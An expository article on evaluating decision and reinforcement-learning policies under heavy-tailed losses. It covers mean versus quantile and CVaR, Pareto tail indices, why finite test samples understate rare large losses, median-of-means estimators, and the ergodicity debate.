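# Heavy-tailed losses and the evaluation of decision policies: averages, quantiles and the limits of tail estimates

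## Policies, outcome distributions and heavy tails

A decision policy is a rule that chooses actions from what it observes. A person may write the rule, as when a grid operator specifies which power lines to switch off if a neighbouring line overloads. A computer may also learn the rule by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. A run (many authors say "episode") is one complete trial of a policy, from the first observation to a single total outcome. The loss of a run is its outcome, counted so that larger is worse, and a gain is a negative loss. Much of the literature adds up rewards instead, so a total reward of −40 there is a loss of 40 here.

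Two runs of the same policy rarely have the same outcome. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, which *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation* (2022) sets out, the policy picks an action, possibly at random, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, either of which may also be random. On the grid, demand and weather vary from day to day and equipment fails without warning. A learned policy may add randomness by sampling its actions from a probability distribution. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also attributes the spread of outcomes to randomness in the policy and the environment. A policy therefore has a distribution of losses, which depends on both the policy and its environment, so the same switching rule has a different distribution on a weaker grid.

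A single score reduces this distribution to one number, usually the average. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for instance, describes policy evaluation as finding the expected total reward of a fixed policy. But two actions can have the same expected return and very different risk profiles, as Bista (2026) notes in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that loses 3 on every run has the same average loss as one that loses nothing on 999 runs in 1,000 and 3,000 on the remaining one.

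### Mean, quantile and CVaR

Write L for the loss of a run. The mean, E[L], is the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. When losses are never negative there is another way to compute it:

E[L] = ∫ P(L > x) dx, taken from 0 to infinity.

The mean loss is the area under the curve that gives, for each x, the chance of losing more than x. That area is finite only if the curve falls quickly enough as x grows.

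The quantile at level p is the loss that a fraction p of runs do not exceed:

q_p = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ p.

The p-quantile of the loss is the median at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.99 it is the loss that 99 runs in 100 stay at or below. People in finance call this quantile value at risk, or VaR.

CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − p of runs. The formula averages all the quantiles from level p upward:

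CVaR_p = (1 / (1 − p)) × ∫ q_u du, taken from u = p to u = 1.

CVaR is also called expected shortfall, superquantile and, among actuaries, conditional tail expectation. Among the worst 1% of runs, the 99% quantile is the smallest loss and the 99% CVaR is the average loss. *Expected Shortfall*, an article that argued for replacing the quantile with CVaR, introduces the two measures with this same comparison.

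Many texts define CVaR more simply as the average of all losses above the quantile, E[L | L > q_p]. This matches the integral formula when the loss varies continuously, but it can give the wrong value when many runs end in exactly the same loss. Acerbi and Tasche warn of this in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), and *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows it again for sequential decisions. Suppose a policy loses nothing on 98% of runs and 100 on the other 2%. The 95% quantile is 0, and the average of the losses above it is 100. But the worst 5% of runs consist of the 2% that lost 100 and another 3% that lost nothing, so their average is 40, which is also what the integral formula gives. This distinction matters in practice because policies that usually incur no loss are common.

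### Heavy tails and the tail index

The upper tail of a loss distribution is its far end, where the large and rare losses lie. The tail is heavy, in the sense used from here on, when the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as a power of x. The cleanest case is the Pareto distribution, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth:

P(L > x) = x^(−α) for x of at least 1.

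The smallest possible loss is 1 in whatever unit suits the problem. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, however large x is. With α = 1.5, losses above 1,000 are about 2.8 times as common as losses above 2,000, and losses above 1 are about 2.8 times as common as losses above 2. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), each further doubling far from the centre cuts the remaining probability by a much larger factor than the doubling before.

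In the area formula for the mean, the area from 0 to 1 is 1, because every loss is at least 1. The rest is the integral of x^(−α) from 1 to infinity, which is finite only if α is above 1 and then equals 1/(α − 1). The mean is therefore α/(α − 1) for α above 1 and infinite otherwise. The variance, which measures spread, also requires the average of L². This is 1 plus the integral of 2x · x^(−α) from 1 to infinity, and it is finite only for α above 2. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of the subject, states the general rule that the average of the nth power of the loss is infinite whenever α is n or less.

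If a loss distribution has an infinite mean, the average of the recorded losses tends to keep growing as records accumulate, rather than settling. Every recorded loss is still finite, and so is the average of any set of records. Chen and Wang stress that finite sample averages are no reason to rule out an infinite-mean model. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, but the sample average approaches it slowly.

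Real losses rarely follow a power law down to the smallest values. The usual assumption is that P(L > x) equals x^(−α) times a factor that changes very slowly at large x, so the power law describes the tail but not ordinary runs. The meaning of "heavy-tailed" also varies between fields. Many probability texts call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential curve. This includes the lognormal distribution, whose moments are all finite. Other authors reserve the term for distributions with infinite variance. Describing losses as "heavy-tailed" may therefore leave open whether their variance is finite.

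### A Pareto loss with α = 1.5

Take α = 1.5, so that the mean is finite and the variance is not. Solving x^(−1.5) = 1 − p for x gives the quantile,

q_p = (1 − p)^(−1/1.5) = (1 − p)^(−2/3).

The median is then 1.59, the 99% quantile 21.5 and the 99.9% quantile 100. The mean is 1.5/0.5 = 3.

Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, simplify the calculation of CVaR for Pareto losses by using the fact that losses above any threshold also follow a Pareto distribution, with the same α and the threshold as the new minimum. The average loss above a threshold is therefore α/(α − 1) times the threshold, so CVaR at any level is α/(α − 1) times the quantile at that level. For α = 1.5 the multiple is 3, so the 99% CVaR is 64.6.

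A normal distribution makes the natural comparison, but there is no standard deviation to copy from the Pareto loss. The table uses two normal distributions with the same mean of 3. The first has a standard deviation of 1. The second has a standard deviation of 7.97, a value that makes its 99% quantile equal to the Pareto one. (It also produces gains on about 35% of runs, which the Pareto loss never does.)

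| | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Normal, same 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.59 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 99% quantile | 21.5 | 5.33 | 21.5 |
| 99.9% quantile | 100 | 6.09 | 27.6 |
| 99% CVaR | 64.6 | 5.67 | 24.2 |

An evaluator who saw only the mean and the 99% quantile could not tell the wider normal distribution from the Pareto, but their losses beyond that quantile differ greatly. The worst 1% of runs lose 24.2 on average under the normal distribution, only slightly more than the 99% quantile, and 64.6 under the Pareto. A loss above 100 occurs in one in 1,000 runs under the Pareto and in fewer than one in 10^33 under the normal distribution.

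The mean of the Pareto loss is also a poor guide to a typical run. About 81% of runs lose less than 3, and the worst 1% account for more than a fifth of the total loss.

A tail index of 1.5 is also close to estimates from real insurance losses. In *Testing the Pareto law through a Stein-Laplace characterization*, Bhati, Ebner and Khandelwal (2026) fitted Pareto tails to a standard set of 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from the 1980s. All their tests rejected the Pareto form when they kept every claim above 1 million kroner, but none did when the cutoff was 1.5 million or higher. From there up to a cutoff of 5 million, the estimates of α were between 1.37 and 1.42. At 10 million the estimate was 1.61, but only 109 claims remained, which implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the rise could easily be chance. These tests don't establish that the tail is Pareto, but an index near 1.5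 describes the losses reasonably well over the range with enough claims to check.

### Where heavy tails arise

Much of the evidence comes from insurance. In *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) report values of 1/α between 0.8 and 1.1 for a set of marine liability claims. That puts the tail index α between about 0.9 and 1.25, so the variance is infinite and the mean may be infinite too. The studies that Chen and Wang collect give an α of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents. Returns on financial assets have lighter tails, typically with a finite mean and an infinite fourth or fifth moment, so their α is at most about 4 or 5.

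Cascading failures are especially relevant here because policies often run the systems in which they happen. When one overloaded line or road fails, its traffic shifts to others, which overload in turn. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cites power-law exponents between 1.3 and 2.0 for the energy that customers went without in North American blackouts between 1984 and 1998. Exponents in this literature need careful reading, because if they describe the probability density, which falls as x^(−(α + 1)), the tail index α is one lower than the exponent, and the mean would not exist anywhere in that range.

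Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*, offer an explanation for such tails. In their model, each point of a network has a random size with a Pareto tail, such as the population of a city. They prove that under mild conditions the cost of a cascade also has a Pareto tail, mostly because a very large cascade tends to occur when one point is far bigger than the rest. Better routing or more capacity can lower the probability of every large loss by a constant factor, but generally does not change α. With α = 1.5, halving those probabilities would reduce the far quantiles by only about 37%.

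The theorem also shows that the tail index depends on how an evaluator measures losses. If multiplying all the sizes by a factor c multiplies the cost by c^δ, the tail index of the cost is α/δ. A cost that grows with the square of the sizes therefore halves the index, so an α of 3, which implies finite variance, becomes 1.5, which implies infinite variance. Taking the logarithm of a Pareto loss instead gives an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed under any of the definitions above.

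Some outcomes cannot be heavy-tailed because they have a ceiling. Examples are a pass-or-fail result, the number of tasks a policy fails out of 100, and the money lost in a game with a fixed stake. Their means and variances always exist. Strictly speaking, most real losses have a ceiling too. Albrecher and Beirlant point to the limits written into insurance contracts and to the total value of the buildings in a flooded area. They find evidence of a ceiling in German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, which follow a power law until the 15 largest observations. Those bend away from it towards an estimated maximum of 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings.

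Suppose a contract caps the example loss at 1,000, so that anything larger counts as 1,000. The mean drops only from 3 to 2.94. A run reaches the cap only about once in 32,000, so a test of 1,000 runs would produce identical records with or without the cap about 97% of the time. The cap also makes the standard deviation finite, but its value depends almost entirely on where the cap is set. It is about 10.7 with a cap of 1,000 and about 63 with a cap of a million. Chen and Wang defend unbounded models of bounded quantities on similar grounds. They argue that these models often fit the data better, and that cutting off the tail by assumption can give results that vary with the cutoff or mislead.

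## How a test average can miss rare large losses

To estimate a policy's mean loss, an evaluator usually runs the policy many times and averages the losses. If the mean is finite, the law of large numbers guarantees that this average approaches it as the number of runs grows, but not that 200 or even 20,000 runs are enough. When rare large losses account for much of the mean, a test may include too few of them or none, and its average is then too low.

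### Disasters missing from the sample

Suppose a steady policy gains 0.5 on every run (a loss of −0.5), while a risky policy gains 1 on 999 runs in 1,000 and loses 2,000 on the remaining one. The risky policy's mean loss is 0.001 × 2,000 − 0.999 × 1, or about 1 per run, so over enough runs it will do worse than the steady policy.

Suppose a test consists of 200 independent runs of each policy. The risky policy gets through n runs without a disaster with probability 0.999^n, which is 82% for 200 runs. Without a disaster, its average gain is 1, twice that of the steady policy. In the other 18% of tests, at least one disaster occurs and the average loss is 9 or more. No 200-run test can produce an average close to the true one, which is a loss of 1.

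Longer tests are more likely to include a disaster, but the chance of seeing none is still 37% with 1,000 runs and 5% with 3,000. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once. Estimating p accurately takes far more runs. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) gives the general rule that, for any fixed relative accuracy, plain simulation needs a number of runs proportional to 1/p. A standard error of 10% of p requires about 100/p runs, or 100,000 in this example.

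Comparing many candidates makes choosing a risky policy more likely, because the evaluator picks the one with the best score. If ten risky policies of this kind each get 3,000 runs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one shows no disaster and so beats the steady policy.

Nothing in this example is heavy-tailed, since the risky policy has only two possible outcomes. A rare loss only has to be large enough to outweigh the ordinary gains. (The 99% quantile misses it too, since it is also a gain of 1.)

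### Slow convergence under heavy tails

The Pareto loss with α = 1.5, by contrast, produces large losses of every size, so a test of 1,000 runs will nearly always contain some. But the mean also depends on losses larger than any the test is likely to contain.

The worst fraction q of runs accounts for a share of the total loss equal to q times the average loss in those runs (the CVaR), divided by the mean loss over all runs. Here the CVaR is 3 × q^(−2/3) and the mean is 3, so the share is q^(1/3). The worst 1% of runs therefore account for 21.5% of the total loss, the worst 0.1% for 10%, and the worst one in a million for 1%.

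Learned policies can have losses at least as concentrated as this. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, where a run's cost adds up its safety violations. One of the algorithms, constrained policy optimization (CPO), trains a policy to keep its mean cost within a budget, here 25. On one task, its policies met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but their worst 10% of runs averaged 139. Those runs accounted for about 73% of the total cost, and the other 90% averaged less than 6. A test of ten runs would have about a 35% chance of including none of the worst 10%. Each run had a fixed maximum length, which limited its cost, so losses can be this concentrated even when their variance is finite.

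For the Pareto loss, the same shares explain how fast the average converges. A test of n runs contains, on average, one loss from the worst 1/n of the distribution, and losses in that region contribute a share n^(−1/3) of the mean. The test's average varies by roughly that share of the mean, depending on whether it draws no such loss, one, or three. The error of the sample mean therefore shrinks as n^(−1/3).

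Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, gives the general rule for stable distributions, the family that sums of such losses approach. The typical error of a sum of n losses grows as n^(1/α) when α is between 1 and 2. Dividing by n gives the error of the average, which shrinks as n^(−1/3) when α is 1.5, compared with n^(−1/2) when the variance is finite. Making the average ten times as accurate therefore takes 100 times as much data when the variance is finite and 1,000 times as much when α is 1.5.

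| Tail index α | Share of total loss in the worst 1% of runs | Error of the average shrinks as | Data needed for ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | n^(−0.5) | 100 times |
| 1.75 | 13.9% | n^(−0.43) | 215 times |
| 1.5 | 21.5% | n^(−0.33) | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 39.8% | n^(−0.2) | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | 65.8% | n^(−0.09) | 100 billion times |

For the Danish fire claims, with α near 1.4, the factor would be about 3,200. The same problem arises in simulation, even though extra runs are easy to generate. *How heavy-tailed distributions affect simulation-generated time averages* examines telecommunications networks in which file sizes have a tail index between 1 and 2, and concludes that accurate averages would require impractically large simulations.

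### How many runs are enough

A convergence rate tells an evaluator how much more data a given improvement costs, but not how many runs a first test needs. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about statistics, proposed a measure called κ (kappa) for this purpose. Let M(n) be the expected absolute distance between the sum of n losses and the mean of that sum. Then κ is the number that satisfies

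M(n) / M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ)).

For normal losses, M(n) grows as the square root of n, so κ is 0. If κ were 1, M(n) would grow as fast as n and averaging would not reduce the error. Taleb uses absolute distances because they remain finite when the variance does not. κ also depends on n, so it describes samples of realistic size as well as the limit of very large ones. For the example loss, κ over the first 100 runs is 0.631, so an average of 100 runs typically differs from the true mean of 3 by about 0.67. For normal losses with the same M(1), the typical difference would be 0.23.

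Taleb then asks how many observations would give an average as accurate as one from 30 normal observations, with both distributions scaled to the same M(1). His answer is 120 for a Student-t distribution with α = 3, a symmetric bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, and 543 for a one-sided Pareto with the same α. For a Pareto with α near 1.14, roughly the "80/20" rule in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, he reports that it takes more than a billion times as many observations as for the normal.

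These figures are too high by his own definition. They come from a shortcut that sets the required number at 30^(1/(1 − κ)). But if M(n) grows as n^(1/(2 − κ)), the error of the average shrinks as n^(−(1 − κ)/(2 − κ)), and setting this equal to 30^(−1/2) gives

n = 30^((2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ)).

Taleb's exact formula for the Student-t gives 44 observations instead of 120. His table of κ values implies about 60 for the Pareto with α = 3, not 543. At α = 1.14, one to two million observations are needed, which is tens of thousands of times the figure for a normal distribution rather than a billion times.

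The corrected numbers still support his main point, but the amount of data needed becomes extreme only as α approaches 1, where several of the insurance estimates lie. A Pareto tail with finite variance, such as α = 3, needs only about twice as much data as a normal distribution to reach this modest accuracy. The example loss with α = 1.5 needs roughly 450 runs.

### Why most tests understate the mean

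The sample average is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible tests equals the true mean. In the risky-policy example, 82% of 200-run tests have an average loss of −1 and the other 18% have a loss of about 10 on average, which together give the correct mean of about 1. But an evaluator usually has only one test, which is probably among the 82% that miss the rare large losses.

The same happens with Pareto losses. When α is between 1 and 2, the fraction of tests whose average falls below the true mean approaches 1/α as the tests get longer, which is two in three for α = 1.5 and four in five for α = 1.25. Adding runs to an already long test makes the underestimates smaller but no less common. A minority of tests contain an exceptionally large loss and overestimate the mean by enough to balance the rest. The loss from a single run falls below the true mean even more often. Taleb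 (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the share at 92% for the 80/20 distribution.

The book also splits the mean into a part from losses below the largest observation in the sample and a hidden part from losses above it. For the example loss, the hidden part averages 19% of the mean in a test of 100 runs and 9% in a test of 1,000. Taleb reports a much larger gap for deaths in armed conflicts, from work with Pasquale Cirillo. They fitted a power-law tail to the historical record, and the mean calculated from the fitted curve was about 3.5 times the average of the recorded conflicts. That ratio depends on the assumption that the fitted tail continues beyond the worst war on record.

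*Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) shows why adding a safety margin to the average works poorly for heavy-tailed losses. If the evaluator wants the chance of an underestimate to fall faster than a certain power of the number of runs, the margin has to grow without limit, which makes the estimate useless. The paper instead uses robust estimators, which a single extreme run cannot move as far.

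### Standard errors from the same runs

Evaluators normally report an average with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the recorded losses divided by the square root of their number. When a test misses rare large losses, they are missing from the standard deviation as well as the average, so the standard error may not show that the average is unreliable.

The risky policy is the extreme case because every outcome is identical in 82% of 200-run tests, which makes the estimated standard error zero. The true standard deviation of a run is about 63, so the true standard error of the average is about 4.5. In those tests, an evaluator would see a perfectly consistent policy and have no statistical reason to run it again.

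The Pareto loss has infinite variance, so there is no correct standard error to estimate. *A tail-regression estimator for heavy-tailed distributions of known tail indices* (2019), which deals with simulation data from quantum physics, explains that the sample mean still converges in such cases but the standard error gives no valid confidence interval. The usual software will still print an interval, because every sample has a finite standard deviation.

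That interval tends to be narrowest when the average is too low. About 37% of 1,000-run tests contain no loss above 100. The average in those tests is typically 2.70 with a standard error of about 0.14, so the upper end of a 95% interval would be 2.98, just below the true mean of 3. A single loss of 1,000 adds about 1 to the average and raises the standard error to about 1. The evaluator can therefore see from the wide interval that an overestimate is unreliable, but has no such warning for an underestimate, which is more common.

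The problem persists in samples of ordinary size even when the variance is finite. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, drew 20,000 samples from each of several known distributions and ran the standard t-test on the true mean. A test at the 5% level should reject the true mean in 5% of samples. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2.5, it rejected the true mean in 13.6% of samples of 50, 11.5% of samples of 100 and 7.9% of samples of 500. The worst result, a rejection rate of 18.8% in samples of 50, came from a mixture in which 95% of observations lay close together and the other 5% came from a skewed lognormal distribution. Of his cases, this mixture is the closest to a policy that usually performs well and occasionally fails badly.

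Heavy tails alone did not cause these errors. A symmetric Student-t distribution with α = 3 gave a rejection rate of 4.7%, because extreme values were equally likely on either side. Policy losses rarely have that symmetry. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded data, so it cannot include losses that did not occur. It reduced the error rate for the Pareto but left it well above 5% at 50 observations. Müller instead fits a separate power-law tail to the largest observations. This reduced the rate for the Pareto to 5.2%, but the rate for the mixture was still 12.2%.

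A similar problem arises in importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent in simulation and then reweights the results to correct for it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that a variance computed from the simulated data is an inherently unreliable sign of convergence. According to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, an estimate can be far below the true probability while the sample variance looks normal.

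A better formula cannot fully solve this. Müller cites a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage that, without further assumptions, no sample, however large, permits an informative conclusion about the mean, even if every moment is finite. This is because a loss too rare to appear in the sample can still change the mean. If any policy is given an extra one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion on each run, its mean loss rises by about 1,000, but there is a 99.7% chance that the added loss never occurs in a test of 3,000 runs.

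The evaluator therefore has to assume something about losses that did not occur in the test. The assumption can be a shape for the tail, as in Müller's method, or a known maximum loss. Suppose the evaluator of the risky policy knows that no run can lose more than 2,000, and sees 200 runs that all gain 1. At 95% confidence, the chance of a disaster could be as high as 1.5%, so the mean loss could be anywhere from −1 to about 29. It would take about 12,000 runs without a disaster to show, at the same confidence, that such a policy beats the steady one.

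## The case for reporting the average

The mean can still be the right quantity to estimate even when slow convergence makes it hard to estimate. Someone who will run a policy many times and bear every loss mainly needs to know the total loss. By the law of large numbers, the total over many independent runs is close to the number of runs times the mean.

The risky policy from the previous section gains 1 on 999 runs in 1,000 and loses 2,000 on the other. Over a million runs it loses about 1 million in total, give or take 6%, while the steady policy gains 500,000. The risky policy's median and 99% quantile are both gains of 1, so an operator who budgeted from either would expect to gain a million. The average can predict the total even when the variance is infinite. For the Pareto loss with α = 1.5, the total of a million runs is typically within about 1% of 3 million.

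Means also add across the parts of a system. Suppose a policy manages two substations, and each loses 100 on 0.8% of runs and nothing otherwise. The mean loss is 0.8 for each and 1.6 for the pair, whether or not the two tend to fail together. The 99% quantile of each substation's loss is 0. If they fail independently, at least one fails on about 1.6% of runs, so the 99% quantile for the pair is 100. If they always fail together, the pair loses 200 on 0.8% of runs, and the quantile is 0. A team that tests each part separately can therefore add the means to get the mean for the whole system, but it cannot get the system's quantile without knowing how often the failures coincide.

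The overall mean is the average of the means under each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. If storms affect 5% of runs, the overall mean is 0.95 times the calm-weather mean plus 0.05 times the storm mean. The evaluator can therefore run as many storm tests as the budget allows and apply the weights afterwards. The overall quantile can't be calculated from the calm-weather and storm quantiles alone.

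### Putting the aversion to disaster into the utility

An obvious objection is that a loss of 2,000 may be far more than 2,000 times as bad as a loss of 1. Expected utility theory treats this as a reason to change the numbers before averaging them. It assigns a utility U(x) to each outcome x and, as Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, define it, ranks options by

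p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the outcomes.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing the mean of some utility function. The person must be able to rank any two gambles. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Small enough changes in probability must not reverse a strict preference. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change how the person ranks them.

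Choosing by a quantile violates the last condition. Suppose gamble A loses 100 with probability 1.5%, and gamble B loses 1 for certain. The 99% quantile of the loss is 100 for A and 1 for B, so we choose B. Now suppose the chosen gamble takes place only if a fair coin lands heads, and otherwise nothing is lost. A then loses 100 with probability 0.75%, so its 99% quantile falls to 0, while B's is still 1. We now choose A, even though the coin toss changes both gambles in the same way.

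Measuring outcomes by their utility can change which policy has the higher average. If the risky policy's rare loss were 300 instead of 2,000, its average gain would be 0.70 per run, compared with 0.5 for the steady policy. But an operator who thinks the loss of 300 is as bad as 1,000 separate losses of 1 would enter it as 1,000. The steady policy would then have the higher average, as it would for any value above 499.

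This works less well when losses are heavy-tailed, because a utility that weights large losses more than proportionally also makes the tail heavier. If an evaluator squares the losses, the average is infinite for a policy with the α = 1.5 Pareto loss, and it is also infinite for a policy with half the chance of every large loss.

The mathematician Karl Menger concluded from problems of this kind that utility must be bounded. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) call his argument invalid in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. A bound is still often reasonable for an evaluator, because further losses hardly matter once a company is bankrupt. However, the bound then largely determines the answer, just as the cap on the Pareto loss determined its standard deviation.

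Doctor and colleagues also note that experiments have long shown that people violate expected utility theory, and that many economists now prefer generalizations of it. This matters less here because an evaluator wants to know how to choose well, not how people usually choose.

### Median-of-means and its guarantee

If the mean is the right target, the problem is estimating it with the sample average, and statisticians have developed alternatives. The simplest is median-of-means. The evaluator splits the n runs into k blocks of m runs each, averages the losses within each block, and reports the median of the k averages. One enormous loss can badly distort its own block's average but cannot move the median far.

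Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, show that for losses with a finite standard deviation σ, the estimate misses the true mean by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most e^(−k/8). By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average misses the mean by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half the block averages do, and the probability of that falls exponentially with k.

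If the variance is finite, the sample average's error is below σ/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ, and in general this is essentially the best possible bound. Median-of-means replaces 1/δ with 32 log(1/δ) when the evaluator chooses the number of blocks to suit δ. At 95% confidence its bound is worse, at 9.8 standard errors (σ/√n) against 4.5 for the average. The two bounds are equal at about 99.4% confidence, and above that median-of-means has the better one, with 15 standard errors against 32 at 99.9% and 21 against 1,000 at 99.9999%. The method is therefore most useful to someone who needs very high confidence, or who makes many estimates and needs all of them to hold.

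No estimator can do much better. Lugosi and Mendelson prove this with two distributions that both give 0 on nearly every run. On the remaining runs, one gives a large positive value and the other an equally large negative value. If that value is rare enough, a sample will often consist entirely of zeros, and any estimator must then give the same answer for both distributions, although their means differ. *Optimality in Mean Estimation* (2023) shows that, even for the particular distribution at hand, median-of-means is close to the best possible, up to constant factors, among estimators that must also perform similarly well on nearby distributions.

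When the variance is infinite, even the best estimates of the average converge more slowly. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. The paper assumes only that the average of |X|^(1 + ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, where X is the reward. With n observations, the error of median-of-means then shrinks as n^(−ε/(1 + ε)), and no estimator has a faster rate that holds for all such distributions. The paper also analyses a truncated mean, which drops observations above a threshold that rises as data accumulate. It achieves the same rate, but the learner has to know a bound on the average of |X|^(1 + ε) in advance.

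For the Pareto loss with α = 1.5, ε can be anything below 0.5, so the guaranteed rate is close to n^(−1/3). The plain average already converges at that rate, so the robust estimators still need 1,000 times as many samples for ten times the accuracy. Their advantage is that the guaranteed error grows much less as the required confidence rises. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% widens the guaranteed error about 14-fold for the plain average, but only by about a third for median-of-means.

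The limit also applies to choosing between policies. Halving the difference between two means quadruples the number of runs needed to tell which policy is better if the variance is finite, and multiplies it by eight if ε = 0.5.

### Median-of-means applied to policies

Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, brought the idea to off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a new policy would perform from records that another policy produced. Their method, ROAM, splits the records into K parts and runs a standard estimator on each. Every part yields an estimate of the total reward that the new policy would collect from any given situation and first action. ROAM takes the median of the K estimates for each situation and action, and averages these medians over the situations in which runs begin. (A variant does the same with estimators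 that reweight the records.)

They tested it on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The records came from 100 runs of a policy that followed a trained policy 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. They added heavy-tailed noise to every reward, estimated the trained policy's value, and repeated this 100 times in each setting. The robust methods were 1.5 to 30 times as accurate as the ordinary ones, measured by root-mean-square error. The advantage over the standard method shrank as the noise became lighter-tailed. Averaging the K estimates instead of taking their median did not solve the problem, so the gain came from the median, not from splitting the data.

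But the noise followed a Student-t distribution centred on zero, so an extreme reward was as likely to be far too high as far too low. When noise is symmetric, the median equals the mean, and discarding extremes doesn't bias the estimate of the mean. Discarding disasters would understate the average loss, because they are extreme in only one direction.

Suppose a test of the risky policy has 1,000 runs, exactly one of which is a disaster, and the evaluator splits them into 20 blocks of 50. Nineteen blocks average a gain of 1, and the block with the disaster averages a loss of about 39. The median of the block averages is a gain of 1, because only one block contains the disaster. The plain average of all 1,000 runs is a loss of 1.001, which equals the policy's true mean.

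This sample is typical. With these blocks, median-of-means gives a gain of 1 unless about half the blocks contain a disaster, which happens in roughly one test in 100 million. A block needs about 700 runs to have a better-than-even chance of including a disaster, so 20 blocks would need about 14,000 runs.

The guarantee still holds, but with σ at about 63 and 50 runs per block, it only bounds the error below 18 with a probability of at least 92%. The actual error is 2, about one standard error of a 1,000-run average. The true means of the risky and steady policies differ by only 1.5, so an error well within the guarantee is enough to rank the wrong policy first.

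The effect on the Pareto loss is milder. The true mean is 3, and the plain average of all 1,000 runs is typically near 2.9. An average of 50 runs is typically about 2.6, so median-of-means with blocks of that size tends to give about 2.6 too. Median-of-means removes the occasional gross overestimate but makes the usual underestimate somewhat larger, which makes it a poor choice for an evaluator worried about hidden losses.

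### Losses that end or compound the game

Multiplying the mean by the number of runs assumes that all those runs will take place. Suppose that, in the version of the risky policy with a rare loss of 300, this loss also closes the operation for good. Out of 10,000 planned runs, the policy will on average complete about 1,000 before the loss occurs, and its expected total gain is about 700. The steady policy gains 5,000, although its mean per run is lower. Averages can still be used in this case if the evaluator treats the whole deployment as one run, or counts the lost future gains as part of the rare loss.

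Compounding is harder to deal with. Peters and Gell-Mann consider a fair coin toss that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The expected factor is 1.05, a gain of 5% per round. But as *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) points out, one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with equal numbers of each loses about 5% per round.

After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, but a player with 50 heads has only about half a percent of the starting amount left. Around 86% of players have lost money. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly one player in 60,000 who gets at least 71 heads. Treating all 100 rounds as one run does not help, since the mean of the whole game is even more favourable than the mean of one round.

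The physicist Ole Peters has built a criticism of economics on this example. He argues that an expected value is an average over many parallel copies of a gamble, but a person lives through one sequence of gambles in time. A quantity is called ergodic if its average over a long time converges to its expected value. When gains and losses add up, the change in wealth per round is ergodic, so the ordinary mean is the right guide. When they multiply, the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic instead. For the coin toss, this change averages (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 = −0.053 per round, so the player should refuse. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that the ordinary mean can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources.

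The argument also applies to learned policies, which are usually trained to maximize an expected total. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) turns the coin toss into a learning task and warns that optimizing the expected value may yield policies whose returns shrink over time. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) conclude that the expected value is a poor objective when the performance of an individual deployed system matters.

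Economists have replied that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. Doctor and colleagues point out that the theory applies even to a choice made only once, with no parallel copies. With a logarithmic utility function, it also advises against the coin toss. Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which the growth rate gives bad advice. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds. In each round, process A is certain to multiply wealth by 1/1,000, while process B multiplies it by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10^(−200,000). A has the higher average growth rate, but it leaves the person with a thousandth of a cent, while B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%.

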